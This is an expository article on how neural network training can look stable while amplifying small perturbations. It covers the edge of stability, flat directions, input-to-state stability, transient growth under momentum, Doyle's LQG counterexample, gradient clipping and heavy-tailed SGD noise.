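# Error amplification and noise in learning systems: how stable training can coexist with unbounded sensitivity to perturbation

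## What stability and sensitivity mean for a learning system

Error amplification in a learning system is the growth of a small change into a large change in the trained model's weights or behaviour. The small change might be a rounding error, one replaced training example or random noise in a gradient. Error amplification is easy to miss because the usual signs of healthy training, a falling loss and weights of moderate size, do not measure it. Understanding how this can happen requires some optimisation and some dynamical systems theory, the mathematical study of rules applied repeatedly to their own output.

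A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss is a single number for how far the outputs lie from the correct answers, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by computing the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) and moving every weight a little way downhill:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

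Here w(t) holds the weights after t steps, ∇L is the gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the step size. Large networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the training set, called a minibatch. The estimate differs from the full gradient by a random error called minibatch noise.

### Training as a repeated map

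The right-hand side of that equation, the update rule, is a map from one set of weights to another, and training applies it many times. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of training on this view. A minimum of the loss is a fixed point, a set of weights that the map leaves unchanged. SGD has one such map for each possible minibatch and picks one at random at each step.

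What the training map does to a small perturbation depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Near a minimum, along a single direction, the loss looks like a parabola ½λx², where x is the distance from the minimum and λ the curvature. The slope at x is λx, so one step of gradient descent turns x into x − ηλx:

x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) x(t)

The distance to the minimum shrinks when the multiplier 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means λ < 2/η. Above that limit, every step overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side. The gap between two runs that start slightly apart follows the same equation, so after t steps a perturbation's size is multiplied by |1 − ηλ|^t.

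A network has as many directions as it has weights. The eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are directions that evolve independently when the loss is quadratic. The eigenvalues are the curvatures along those directions, and the largest is called the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate the limit with a quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 the limit is about 22 and the multipliers are −0.8 and 0.91, so both directions converge. At η = 0.11 the limit drops to about 18 and the steep direction's multiplier becomes −1.2. A perturbation along that direction grows roughly 9,000-fold in 50 steps, while the shallow direction still converges.

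The sharpness limit depends on the optimiser. Polyak momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one, raises it to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at the common setting β = 0.9. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained the same small network with ten optimisers over a wide range of learning rates. Once they rescaled each learning rate by how much the optimiser enlarges a constant gradient, the sharpness curves nearly coincided until close to the limit. This suggests that sharpness before the limit depends mainly on the network and the task, and that the optimiser mainly determines where sharpening stops.

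Training can still work when the sharpness rises above 2/η. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) follows an image classifier trained on full batches at η = 0.01, where the limit is 200. The sharpness rose past 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as the multiplier predicts, and the loss went up. But the oscillation pushed the weights towards flatter ground, the sharpness fell back below 200, and the oscillation died down. The cycle repeated for the rest of training while the loss fell over the long run. This regime is called the edge of stability. Avoiding it can make training very slow. In the 2021 experiments, the sharpness of one image network climbed from 6.3 to about 2,228 when the steps were vanishingly small, so the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009 to stay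 within the limit throughout. The 2/η limit is best read as a local test, which predicts what a small perturbation does at the current weights but is much less useful for predicting where the run ends up.

### One weight under noise

Now add noise. Let x be the distance from the minimum along one direction, and let

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

where a = 1 − ηλ and the noise is independent at each step, with mean zero and variance s². Multiplying by a multiplies the variance by a², and the fresh noise adds s², so V(t+1) = a²V(t) + s². If a lies strictly between −1 and 1, the variance settles at s²/(1 − a²).

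With a = 0.99 (a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 1, say), the long-run variance is about 50 s², so the typical deviation is about seven times the noise in a single step. The effect of each perturbation fades slowly, halving every 69 steps. With a = 1 and no noise, x stays where it is, which looks perfectly stable. With noise, the effects of past perturbations never fade, and the variance after t steps is t·s², which grows without limit. After 10 steps the variances in the two cases are 9.2 s² and 10 s², which are hard to tell apart, but after 10,000 steps they are 50 s² and 10,000 s².

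Zero curvature gives a multiplier of exactly 1, and it is common in networks with more weights than numbers to fit. Chemnitz and colleagues point out that when such a network reaches zero loss, the Hessian has rank at most qN, for N training examples with q outputs each, and every remaining direction is flat. A network with a million weights, 50,000 examples and ten outputs therefore has at least half a million flat directions. In the quadratic approximation, persistent noise makes the weights wander without limit along each of them while the loss stays the same.

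The parameters keep wandering only if the noise persists. At a solution that fits every example exactly, each minibatch gradient is zero, so minibatch noise vanishes and no longer moves them. Rounding error and noise deliberately added to the gradient can persist there.

### Where a perturbation enters and where its effect shows

Flat directions show that asking whether a system is stable requires specifying both the perturbation and where its effect is measured. A perturbation can enter through the starting weights, the gradients, the data or the arithmetic. *Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists round-off, noisy measurements, inaccurate formulas and approximate side calculations among the sources of gradient error. The effect of a perturbation can be measured in the weights, the loss or the model's behaviour,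 and the three results can differ completely.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. If 0.1 is added to w₂, no training prediction changes, so gradient descent never corrects the error. The gain stays at 1 when measured in the weights and is 0 when measured in the training loss. On a new input with x₂ = 1,000, the prediction changes by 100, which is a gain of 1,000.

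Two sets of weights can also be far apart and compute the same function. If a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, the weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) are more than one unit apart, but both leave the input unchanged. The size of a gain in the weights therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether it is harmful.

Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, makes a related distinction between the stability of the learning dynamics and the robustness of the trained model's outputs. A model can train stably and still fail under carefully chosen changes to its inputs.

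### The notions of stability

Part of the confusion about stability comes from the fields that study it. Katende (2025), in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, notes that dynamical systems, numerical analysis, statistical learning and optimisation each define stability formally in their own way, usually for different objects. Six notions of stability are relevant here.

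Boundedness means that the weights never leave some fixed region. If the region is 10 units across, two runs can never be more than 10 units apart, but this doesn't limit the gain, the factor by which a perturbation grows. A perturbation of one millionth that grows to 10 has a gain of ten million, and a smaller perturbation could have a larger gain.

A resting point is asymptotically stable if an undisturbed system that starts nearby stays nearby and converges to it. The scalar system meets both conditions when a = 0.99, but when a = 1 it stays nearby without converging.

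Input-to-state stability (ISS) brings the disturbance in. It requires a bound of the form

distance at step t ≤ β(starting distance, t) + γ(largest disturbance)

in which β fades to zero as t grows, and γ is zero for zero disturbance and increases with its size. For a = 0.99 and disturbances no larger than d, the bound is 0.99^t·|x(0)| + 100d. For a = 1 no such bound exists, since a constant push of d moves the system by t·d. The definition covers every bounded disturbance, however large, and many systems fail it for that reason. Cui and colleagues therefore work with small-disturbance ISS, which asks for the same bound only when the disturbance stays below some threshold. Gradient descent has one or the other property only under conditions on the loss and the step size.

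Incremental stability requires the distance between any two trajectories to shrink to zero. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, show that this property neither implies nor is implied by convergence to a single bounded trajectory. The rule x(t+1) = x(t)/2 + t shows that the first implication fails, because the distance between any two trajectories halves at every step while both go to infinity.

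It also matters whether the two trajectories receive the same noise. With a = 0.99, two copies merge if their noise is identical, but if it is independent, their difference has a long-run variance of about 100 s². *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability* (Pham, 2007) proves the general version for continuous-time systems. Under separate noises, the mean-square distance stays bounded after a transient, but the noise does not vanish when the trajectories come close. Interpreting the difference between two training runs therefore requires knowing whether they received the same noise.

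Uniform stability, a concept from statistical learning, measures sensitivity to changes in the training data. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call a training algorithm ε-uniformly stable if, whatever the dataset, replacing one training example changes the loss on any example by at most ε, in expectation over the algorithm's randomness. The expected gap between training loss and loss on fresh data is then also at most ε. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, calls the requirement "deliberately stringent", since one bound must hold for every test point and every pair of datasets that differ in one example. Hardt and colleagues' definition still allows individual runs on two such datasets to differ widely, because it limits only the difference in average loss.

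The proof uses the largest factor by which one update can multiply the distance between any two sets of weights. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss whose curvature never exceeds K, that factor is at most 1 for learning rates η up to 2/K, which is equivalent to the 2/η limit on curvature.

The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of the gain per step. In the scalar system it is ln|a|, which is −0.01 for a = 0.99, zero for a = 1, and +0.18 for a = −1.2. With minibatches the multiplier varies from step to step, so the exponent averages the logarithms of different gains. Chemnitz and colleagues report that at a typical zero-loss minimum, a negative exponent makes the minimum locally stable under SGD and a positive one rules that out. A positive exponent in a system whose motion stays bounded indicates chaos. Katende stresses that an exponent of zero or less rules out only exponential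 growth, since a cumulative gain that grows like t or t² still has exponent zero.

| Notion | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundedness | The weights stay in a fixed region | The gain of a perturbation inside the region |
| Asymptotic stability | An undisturbed system returns to its resting point from nearby | The effect of disturbances that keep coming |
| ISS | Bounded disturbances cause bounded deviations, which shrink with the disturbance | How large the bound is, and so whether it is any use |
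| Incremental stability | Two trajectories with the same inputs merge | Whether they stay bounded, and what separate noise does |
| Uniform stability | One replaced example barely changes the expected loss on any example | The distance between the weights, and between individual runs |
| Negative Lyapunov exponent | Very small perturbations eventually die out exponentially | Larger perturbations, temporary growth, and the variance across runs |

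### Four senses of "unbounded"

A gain is unbounded in time if it exceeds any fixed limit after enough training. The scalar system with a = 1 is a mild case, since under noise its typical deviation grows as the square root of t. A positive Lyapunov exponent is a severe case, since tiny perturbations grow exponentially on average. The gain is then strictly unbounded only in the limit of infinitesimal perturbations, because any finite separation in a bounded region eventually stops growing.

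The same arithmetic applies after training, when sensitivity can grow without bound as the horizon (the number of consecutive steps the model takes) gets longer. In a closed loop, where a model's output changes its own next input, the horizon replaces t. If each step adds an error e and enlarges the existing error by 5 per cent, the total after 100 steps is about 2,600e. A test of single steps on correct inputs would never reveal this growth.

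A system's response can also be bounded only for disturbances below a certain size. For example, a loss might be a parabola near its minimum and have a constant slope of 1 further out. A constant gradient error of 0.5 shifts the resting point by a fixed amount, but an error of 1.5 exceeds the slope everywhere, so the weight drifts indefinitely. Here the gain is unbounded in disturbance size, and small-disturbance ISS is the strongest guarantee available.

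The last sense concerns statistical moments, such as the variance, which can grow without bound even when each individual run looks stable. Suppose that half of all minibatches have curvature 0.5/η and half have 2.5/η. The average, 1.5/η, is below the limit of 2/η. The multipliers are 0.5 and −1.5, and the average of the logarithms of their absolute values is −0.14, so the Lyapunov exponent is negative and two runs with the same minibatches merge. But the average of the squared multipliers is 1.25, so the variance across runs grows by at least a quarter at every step. The weights settle into a stable distribution with infinite variance. Most runs stay close to the minimum, but a few move very far from it. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu, 2020) proved that this happens in ordinary linear regression, even when extreme values are very rare in the data. With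 Gaussian inputs, the tails grow heavier as the learning rate or the curvature rises, or as the minibatch shrinks.

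## Testing an optimiser against disturbances

A convergence proof normally assumes that the optimiser has exact gradients and exact arithmetic. It shows where the weights end up, but not how far a disturbance can move them along the way or what happens if the disturbance never stops. Both effects can be arbitrarily large in systems that converge when undisturbed.

### Growth before decay

Take two weights whose errors are x and y, and let the error in x feed into y:

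x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t)

y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) + K x(t)

The matrix of this system has 0.9 twice on its diagonal and K as its only nonzero off-diagonal entry. Both eigenvalues are 0.9 whatever K is, so both errors eventually vanish. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, then at each step y loses a tenth of its value and gains K x, which gives y(t) = K·t·0.9^(t−1). This rises to about 3.9K near step 10 before it decays. With K = 100 the peak is 387, and y doesn't fall below 1 again until step 88. The peak is finite for each K but grows in proportion to K, so no single bound holds for every K, and the eigenvalues can't be used to predict the peak's size.

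A perturbation to a stable system can grow before it decays, which physicists call transient growth. *Time-stepping and Krylov methods for large-scale instability problems* (2018) describes a linearly stable fluid flow in which a perturbation's energy rises 300-fold before it dies away. This requires a matrix whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular. A matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors is called normal, and *Krylov methods for large-scale dynamical systems* (2023) explains that short-run and long-run stability coincide for such matrices. Plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss avoids transient growth because the Hessian is symmetric, which makes the update matrix normal.

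Momentum takes an optimiser out of it. The next step then depends on the previous weights as well as the current ones, and the matrix that advances the pair is not normal. Mohammadi, Samuelson and Jovanović (2021), in *Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms*, worked out the peak for quadratic losses, using the settings that give the fastest convergence. It grows with the square root of the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For Polyak momentum and a condition number of 10,000, their bounds put the worst-case error at 25 to 27 times its initial size, around step 50. Nesterov's version of momentum has a simple cure: if the first two iterates are equal, the error never exceeds its starting value. The same trick fails for Polyak's version. (In a real network the curvature also changes as training proceeds, so one has to study a product of different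 matrices.)

The pair x and y is a small model of systems in which one set of weights learns and a second tracks a target that depends on the first. Bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem is nested inside another, is an example. Suppose each part multiplies its own error by at most γ per step and the coupling is no stronger than K. Ariq and Wiest (2026) proved in *Transient Amplification in Cascaded Gradient Methods* that no such system, of any dimension, amplifies more at any step than the x and y pair with γ on the diagonal. The peak scales as K/(1 − γ), so a weak coupling into a slow learner can produce as high a peak as a strong coupling into a fast one.

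The test is to compute the size of the matrix's t-th power for every t and take the maximum. An experimenter without the matrix can perturb the system and record the largest deviation over time rather than the last one. When the powers are awkward to compute, the Kreiss constant gives a lower bound on their peak size, though the peak can be well above it. The constant is calculated from the inverse of zI − J, where J is the matrix, I the identity and z ranges over complex numbers outside the unit circle. For the pair above with strong coupling and γ close to 1, the constant settles at about two thirds of the peak.

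Persistent disturbances have a larger effect. A constant push of size d on x leaves x resting at 10d and y at 100Kd, and steady random noise builds up in y in a similar way. The system is still ISS, as every linear system with eigenvalues inside the unit circle is, but the bound is very large.

Ariq and Wiest also found a limit on the amplification when y actually minimises a quadratic that depends on x. The coupling and the speed of y are then linked, and under some symmetry conditions the amplification is at most 1 + R, where R is how far the best y moves when x moves by one unit. They remove the lag by moving y straight to its best value for the newest x (a Newton step), but this can't make the problem itself less sensitive. With K = 100 the best y is 1,000x, so exact tracking sends y to 900 after a single step, above the old peak of 387. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether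 the user cares about distance from the current target or from the final resting point.

### Doyle's counterexample

Control engineers found in the 1970s that convergence does not guarantee robustness. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) steers a linear system with the feedback that minimises a quadratic cost on the system's state and on the control effort. The loop has generous safety margins. It remains stable if the control acts with anything above half its assumed strength, and it tolerates a phase lag of up to 60 degrees. But LQR requires exact knowledge of the state. When measurements are noisy or incomplete, the optimal design applies the same feedback to an estimate from a Kalman filter, which combines the measurements with a model of the system. This design is called LQG, and it was not known whether it kept any of LQR's margins until *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle,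 1978) showed that none are guaranteed.

His counterexample has two state variables, one control and one measurement. Let m be the true strength of the control divided by the strength that the filter assumes, so m = 1 means that the model is right. The loop can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/p, where p = (2 + √(4+q))(2 + √(4+σ))

Here q is the weight on state errors in the cost and σ is the intensity of the noise on the state. With q = σ = 1, p is about 17.9, and a control 6 per cent stronger than assumed destabilises the loop. With q = σ = 10,000, an excess of 0.01 per cent is enough. Each of these controllers is stable and optimal for the model it was built on. Raising either q or σ shrinks the margin in this example, although engineers had often raised such weights, or assumed more noise, in the belief that this made a design less sensitive.

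Doyle's immediate advice was to test the margins of each design, and perhaps to give up some optimality by adding fictitious noise when designing the filter. Robust control went further and made uncertainty part of the design problem. The designer specifies a set of disturbances or model errors and looks for a controller that works for all of them. H∞ control, its best-known form, minimises the largest gain from disturbance to error. Sontag's *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* explains that such gains suit linear systems but have limited use for nonlinear ones. ISS instead lets the size of the response be a nonlinear function of the size of the disturbance.

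### How steep the loss is when it is high

Training is nonlinear, so ISS is the natural standard to hold gradient descent to. The result of Cui and colleagues shows what the loss must look like for gradient descent to meet it. They begin with the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. Let r be the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. The condition requires a constant c > 0 such that

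|∇L|² ≥ c·r

everywhere. In words, the ground may not be nearly flat where the loss is high. Convexity is not required. Many losses meet the condition near their minimum and break it far away, so Cui and colleagues replace it with |∇L| ≥ α(r), where α(r) is a guaranteed minimum steepness at excess loss r. An earlier paper, *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (2023), took the same approach in continuous time; discrete steps need their own proof, since a step can overshoot.

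The core of the proof is a single inequality. If e is the error in the gradient and the learning rate η is at most 1 divided by the largest curvature among points with no more than the current loss, then one step changes the loss by at most

(η/2)·(|e|² − |∇L|²)

So the loss falls whenever the gradient is larger than its error. Everything else depends on how α behaves as r grows.

Suppose first that α is merely positive whenever r is. Without errors, the loss always falls and gradient descent converges from any start. But α may be tiny at high loss, where even a small disturbance could outweigh it. The algorithm still satisfies integral ISS, a bound that depends on the accumulated disturbance instead of its largest value. Under a constant disturbance, this bound grows without limit. Cui and colleagues note that, in discrete time, integral ISS is equivalent to convergence from every starting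 point without disturbances, so a convergence proof alone can't guarantee anything stronger globally. *From Cursed to Competitive* (2026) shows that a stable algorithm does inherit ISS near the minimum, for small disturbances and nearby starts.

If α increases with r but may level off at some height G, then for any error smaller than G, the slope exceeds the error once the loss is high enough, and the loss can't climb past that point. This property is small-disturbance ISS. The published guarantee covers errors below G/2, a safety factor that keeps the decrease in the proof comfortably large. If α increases without limit, the same argument holds for errors of any size, and the system is fully ISS. If α(r) is proportional to √r, which is the original PL condition, the system is exponentially ISS, meaning that the excess loss shrinks by a fixed fraction per step until it nears a floor of |e|²/c.

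| Steepness α(r) | Guarantee | Example loss | Effect of a constant push of 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Integral ISS | ½ log(1+x²) | Rests at 0.5 from starts between 0 and 2; escapes from starts above 2 |
| Increasing, may level off | Small-disturbance ISS | √(1+x²) | Rests at 0.44 |
| Increasing without limit | ISS | ¼x⁴ | Rests at 0.74 |
| Proportional to √r | Exponential ISS | ½x² | Rests at 0.4 |

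The first, second and fourth losses in the table all have curvature 1 at their minimum, so any test at the minimum, including the 2/η test, gives the same result for all three, even though they sit on different rungs. *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Sontag, 2026) makes the general point that a loss's shape near its minimum and its robustness to disturbances depend on opposite ends of the same inequality, and neither implies the other.

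Even full ISS does not bound the gain, the ratio of deviation to disturbance. The loss ¼x⁴ has slope x³, so a disturbance of one millionth to the gradient moves the resting point by 0.01, a gain of 10,000. The gain grows without bound as the disturbance shrinks to zero. ISS permits this because the deviation itself also goes to zero.

Large networks also violate several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires a unique minimiser and a loss that goes to infinity in every direction, which excludes the flat directions of a network with spare weights. It also requires a learning rate η small enough that η times the curvature is at most 1, whereas this product stays near 2 in a network at the edge of stability. For such networks, the ladder is a guide to what can go wrong but gives no guarantees.

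### A loss whose pull never exceeds 1

The loss in the second row of the table, √(1+x²), is smooth and convex, and undisturbed descent converges from every starting point for any learning rate up to 1. Its slope, x/√(1+x²), acts as a restoring force that pulls x towards zero, but the size of this force stays below 1 however far x is from zero.

Add a constant push d to every gradient, directed away from the minimum:

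x(t+1) = x(t) − η·(x(t)/√(1+x(t)²) − d)

For a push d, the iterate rests where the two forces balance, at x = d/√(1−d²). A push of 0.9 leaves it at about 2.06, a push of 0.99 at about 7.0, and a push of 0.999 at about 22.3. Raising the push by only 0.009, from 0.99 to 0.999, moves the resting point by more than 15. At a push of 1 or more, there is no balance point and x goes to infinity.

The threshold is easy to miss. A tester who tries only pushes up to 0.5 finds a gain of at most 1.15 and might reasonably assume the gain stays small for larger pushes. The escape can also be very slow. At a push of exactly 1 and η = 0.1, a run that starts at zero reaches only about 53 after a million steps, so a short run would appear to have settled. With a push of 1.1, it would reach about 10,000 in the same number of steps. A useful test therefore raises the disturbance in stages, starts some runs far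 from the minimum, and checks whether the response grows faster than the push.

### Losses that level off

The function √(1+x²) is, up to a constant, the pseudo-Huber loss, which statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers. The ordinary Huber loss and the absolute error have bounded slopes for the same reason. The loss in logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no labels, also has a bounded slope. Sontag's 2026 paper gives a case with one weight and two examples, an input of 1 with label 0 and an input of 2 with label 1. The slope tends to 1 for large positive weights and to −2 for large negative ones. A steady upward push of 1 or more therefore sends the weight to infinity, while a downward push must be at least 2 to send it to minus infinity. The slope of squared error in linear regression is unbounded. Deep networks are harder to classify because the gradient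 for one layer also depends on the weights in the others.

The best-studied case is LQR when an algorithm learns the feedback by gradient descent instead of solving for it. These policy gradient methods usually estimate the gradient from experiments or simulations, so errors are unavoidable. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (Sontag, 2025) works through the simplest example, in which a single number k sets the strength of the feedback and the cost is (1+k²)/(2k). The best value is k = 1. As k grows, the cost rises without limit, but its slope levels off at ½. A constant error that pushes k upward by 0.4 in the gradient moves the resting point to about 2.2, and an error of 0.49 moves it to about 7.1. With an error of ½, there is no resting point.

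This problem is in continuous time. The discrete-time version satisfies the original PL condition, because feedback that is too strong makes a sampled system unstable and the cost rises steeply. However, Sontag shows that the PL constant falls to zero as the sampling interval does, so the protection is weak when sampling is fast.

Cui and colleagues proved small-disturbance ISS for the general continuous-time LQR problem, then tested the result on a simulated cart balancing a pole. They disturbed each entry of the gradient with a sum of 100 sine waves. At the lower of two disturbance levels, ordinary gradient descent came close to the optimum after about 15,000 steps and stayed there. At 20 times that level, the disturbance drove the feedback out of the range that keeps the pole balanced, and the run ended. These results are consistent with a threshold, but the two levels are too far apart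 to locate it.

They ran the same test on natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient to suit the geometry of the problem. It needed only about 500 steps at the lower noise level but also failed at the higher one. In the one-number example, rescaling turns the slope into k − 1/k, which grows without limit. This solves the problem of the bounded force if the disturbance enters after the rescaling. If the error is in the original gradient, the rescaling multiplies both the slope and the error by 2k, so the threshold stays at ½. Sontag describes another remedy, which is to write k as a product of two layers of weights, as in a small linear network. For a system with one state and one control, this restores the original PL condition in regions where the two layers stay sufficiently unequal in size.

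### Clipping and projection

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard in training, shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit C to length C. This limits the restoring force of every loss to C. For example, the parabola ½x² with its gradient clipped at 1 behaves like the Huber loss, and any constant push above 1 that enters after the clipping drives x to infinity. Clipping therefore weakens the system's stability from exponential ISS to small-disturbance ISS. Rounding error in the weight update is a disturbance that enters after the clipping.

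If an error instead enters the gradient before clipping, clipping shortens it along with the signal, so no single bad minibatch can move the weights by more than ηC. On the parabola, a constant push of 5 still leaves x resting at 5, and clipping only slows its approach. When minibatches are uneven, though, clipping can reverse the average gradient. Suppose one minibatch in ten has a gradient of +20 and the rest have −1. The average is +1.1, but after clipping at 1 it is −0.8, so descent moves the weight the wrong way on average. The choice of clipping limit needs to account for both the disturbances it lets through and the useful gradients it shortens.

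Another remedy is projection, which returns the weights to the nearest point of a chosen region after each step. Paul, Shenoy and Mahindrakar (2026) suggest it in *Stochastic Recursive Inclusions under Biased Perturbations* for cases where the weights might not stay bounded. They study gradient errors that combine random noise with a persistent bias, under a shrinking learning rate. If the underlying dynamics are ISS and the weights stay bounded, a sufficiently small bias leaves the weights near the optimum. *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* (2025) treats purely random disturbances. For √(1+x²) with a push of 1.1, projection onto the region from −10 to 10 stops the escape, but x comes to rest on the boundary at 10, and a wider region would leave it further from the minimum.

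## Measuring how gradient noise spreads the weights

A steady error in the gradient moves the point where the weights settle. With random, mean-zero errors on a quadratic loss, the average over many runs still ends at the minimum, but individual runs scatter around it. The size of this scatter depends strongly on curvature, and the training loss hardly reflects it.

### Steep and flat directions

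Take one direction with curvature λ and let each gradient contain an independent error of variance s². A step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ and adds η times the error, so the variance follows

V(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)² V(t) + η²s²

It stops changing at

V = ηs² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

With η = 0.1, the long-run variance V is about 0.053 s² in a direction of curvature 1 and about 50 s² in one of curvature 0.001. The typical deviation is therefore about 30 times larger in the flat direction. On average, the deviation raises the loss by ½λV, or ηs²/(2(2 − ηλ)), which depends only weakly on λ here. The steep direction adds 0.026 s² to the loss, and the flat one adds 0.025 s².

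The training loss therefore doesn't show where the weights have spread. This matters if the model is later used on data for which the loss is curved along the direction that was flat in training. If that curvature is 1, the same spread adds 25 s² to the loss on the new data, a thousand times what it added in training.

The flat direction is also slow to reach its long-run variance. The steep direction reaches half of its long-run variance in about three steps, but the flat one takes about 3,500, and after 1,000 steps its variance is only 9 s². Fluctuations over a short stretch of one run therefore understate the spread. It is better to train several copies from the same weights with independent noise and record how far apart they are at increasing times, along both flat and steep directions.

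### Noise that weakens where the loss is flat

The calculation assumed equally strong noise in every direction, but the strength of minibatch noise usually varies with direction. If moving the weights in some direction barely changes the prediction on any example, each example's gradient is small in that direction, so minibatch gradients differ little along it. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, review several studies in which the noise covariance was roughly proportional to the Hessian near a minimum. If s² = cλ for some constant c, the long-run variance becomes ηc/(2 − ηλ), which is almost the same in all directions.

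Kühn and Rosenow also correct for the usual practice of training in epochs, each of which uses every example once. If the weights barely move during an epoch, the minibatch gradient errors in it sum to zero, so later errors offset earlier ones. In flat directions, the resulting displacements largely cancel, which reduces the variance of the weights. In steep directions, the weights return toward the minimum before the offsetting errors occur, so the variance changes little. With M minibatches per epoch, learning rate η and momentum β, the changeover is at a curvature λ of about 3(1 − β)/(ηM). Below it, the variance falls in proportion to λ.

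The table shows the example with these corrections applied, using η = 0.1, no momentum, 1,000 minibatches per epoch and a noise variance of 1 in the steep direction.

| Noise | Variance at λ = 1 | Variance at λ = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally strong in both directions | 0.053 | 50 |
| Proportional to curvature | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Proportional to curvature, each example once per epoch | 0.052 | 0.0016 |

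Kühn and Rosenow tested the prediction on LeNet, a small image network with about 137,000 weights, along the 5,000 steepest directions of its Hessian. Over 20 epochs late in training, the variance below the changeover grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, where the predicted power was 1. Feng and Tu had earlier found that SGD's variance falls as directions get flatter. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) treats this result as an anomaly, because in a system at thermal equilibrium the variance would rise. Kühn and Rosenow attribute part of the pattern to Feng and Tu's method of analysis, which took its directions from the path of the weights. But Gross, Raulf and Räth (2023), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, derived a similar relation for a two-layer linear network, where it comes from the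 coupling between layers and is absent when there is only one layer.

The objection therefore removes most of the flat-direction problem for ordinary minibatch noise, but two reservations remain. First, the LeNet weights drifted steadily while the loss stayed level, and Kühn and Rosenow subtracted this drift before computing variances. Any measure of how far the weights travel has to include it. Second, noise from other sources need not be weaker in flatter directions. If someone adds equal noise to every gradient component to protect the privacy of the training data, the first row of the table applies.

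### What momentum costs

With Polyak momentum β, a single gradient error keeps pushing the weights for many steps. The long-run variance becomes

V = ηs²(1 + β) / (λ(1 − β)(2(1 + β) − ηλ))

For η = 0.1, λ = 1 and β = 0.9, this is 0.51 s², nearly ten times the value without momentum. Reducing η to 0.01 brings it back to 0.050 s², but progress in flat directions is then no faster than without momentum.

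Mohammadi, Razaviyayn and Jovanović (2022), in *Tradeoffs between convergence rate and noise amplification for momentum-based accelerated optimization algorithms*, proved that some such price is unavoidable. They measure speed by the settling time T = 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which the slowest-decaying error shrinks per step. At its fastest setting, gradient descent has a settling time of about κ/2, where κ is the condition number, and Polyak momentum needs only about √κ/2. For quadratic losses with n weights and largest curvature L, every constant choice of learning rate and momentum (Polyak's, Nesterov's or a mixture) satisfies

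T × J ≥ (n − 1) κ² s² / (4L²)

where J is the total variance on the least favourable loss with that condition number. At a fixed settling time, doubling κ quadruples the least variance that the bound allows.

Suppose κ is 10,000 and L is 1. At its fastest setting, gradient descent settles in about 5,000 steps and has a variance of 10,000 s² in the flattest direction. Polyak momentum settles in about 50 steps, and its variance there is 500,000 s². When n is large, this setting is within about 1 per cent of the bound, so no other constant setting could be as fast and much less noisy. (Nesterov's method can also be exponentially sensitive to a small change in its starting point or data, which is a separate problem from noise.)

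Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish gradient noise from iterate noise, which enters the weights directly. Rounding, quantisation and communication errors are examples. The learning rate does not scale iterate noise down, so if its variance is q², plain gradient descent has a long-run variance of

V = q² / (ηλ(2 − ηλ))

At λ = 1, reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the variance due to gradient noise from 0.053 s² to 0.005 s², but raises the variance due to iterate noise from 5.3 q² to 50 q². The variance from iterate noise rises because the weights recover more slowly from each error, while new errors stay the same size. With momentum, slowing the algorithm can also make the variance from gradient noise arbitrarily small, but the smallest achievable variance from iterate noise eventually grows in proportion to the settling time. If lowering the learning rate increases the long-run spread of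 the weights, the dominant noise probably enters after the gradient is computed.

### Random curvature and Kesten's theorem

So far every step has had the same multiplier. In SGD each minibatch has its own curvature, so the multiplier changes at random from step to step:

x(t+1) = A(t) x(t) + B(t)

A(t) is 1 − ηλ for the current minibatch, and B(t) is the usual additive noise. Randomness in A is called multiplicative noise, and its effect grows with distance from the minimum.

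Harry Kesten's theorem of 1973 describes the long-run distribution of such a process. If the mean of ln|A| is negative, x converges to a stationary distribution from any starting point. If the mean of |A|^α is also exactly 1 for some α > 0, then under mild conditions the probability that |x| exceeds a large value u is proportional to u^(−α). The exponent α is called the tail index. Moments of order α and above are infinite, so the variance is infinite if α is 2 or less. This can happen even when B has light tails, because B affects how often large values of x occur but not the exponent.

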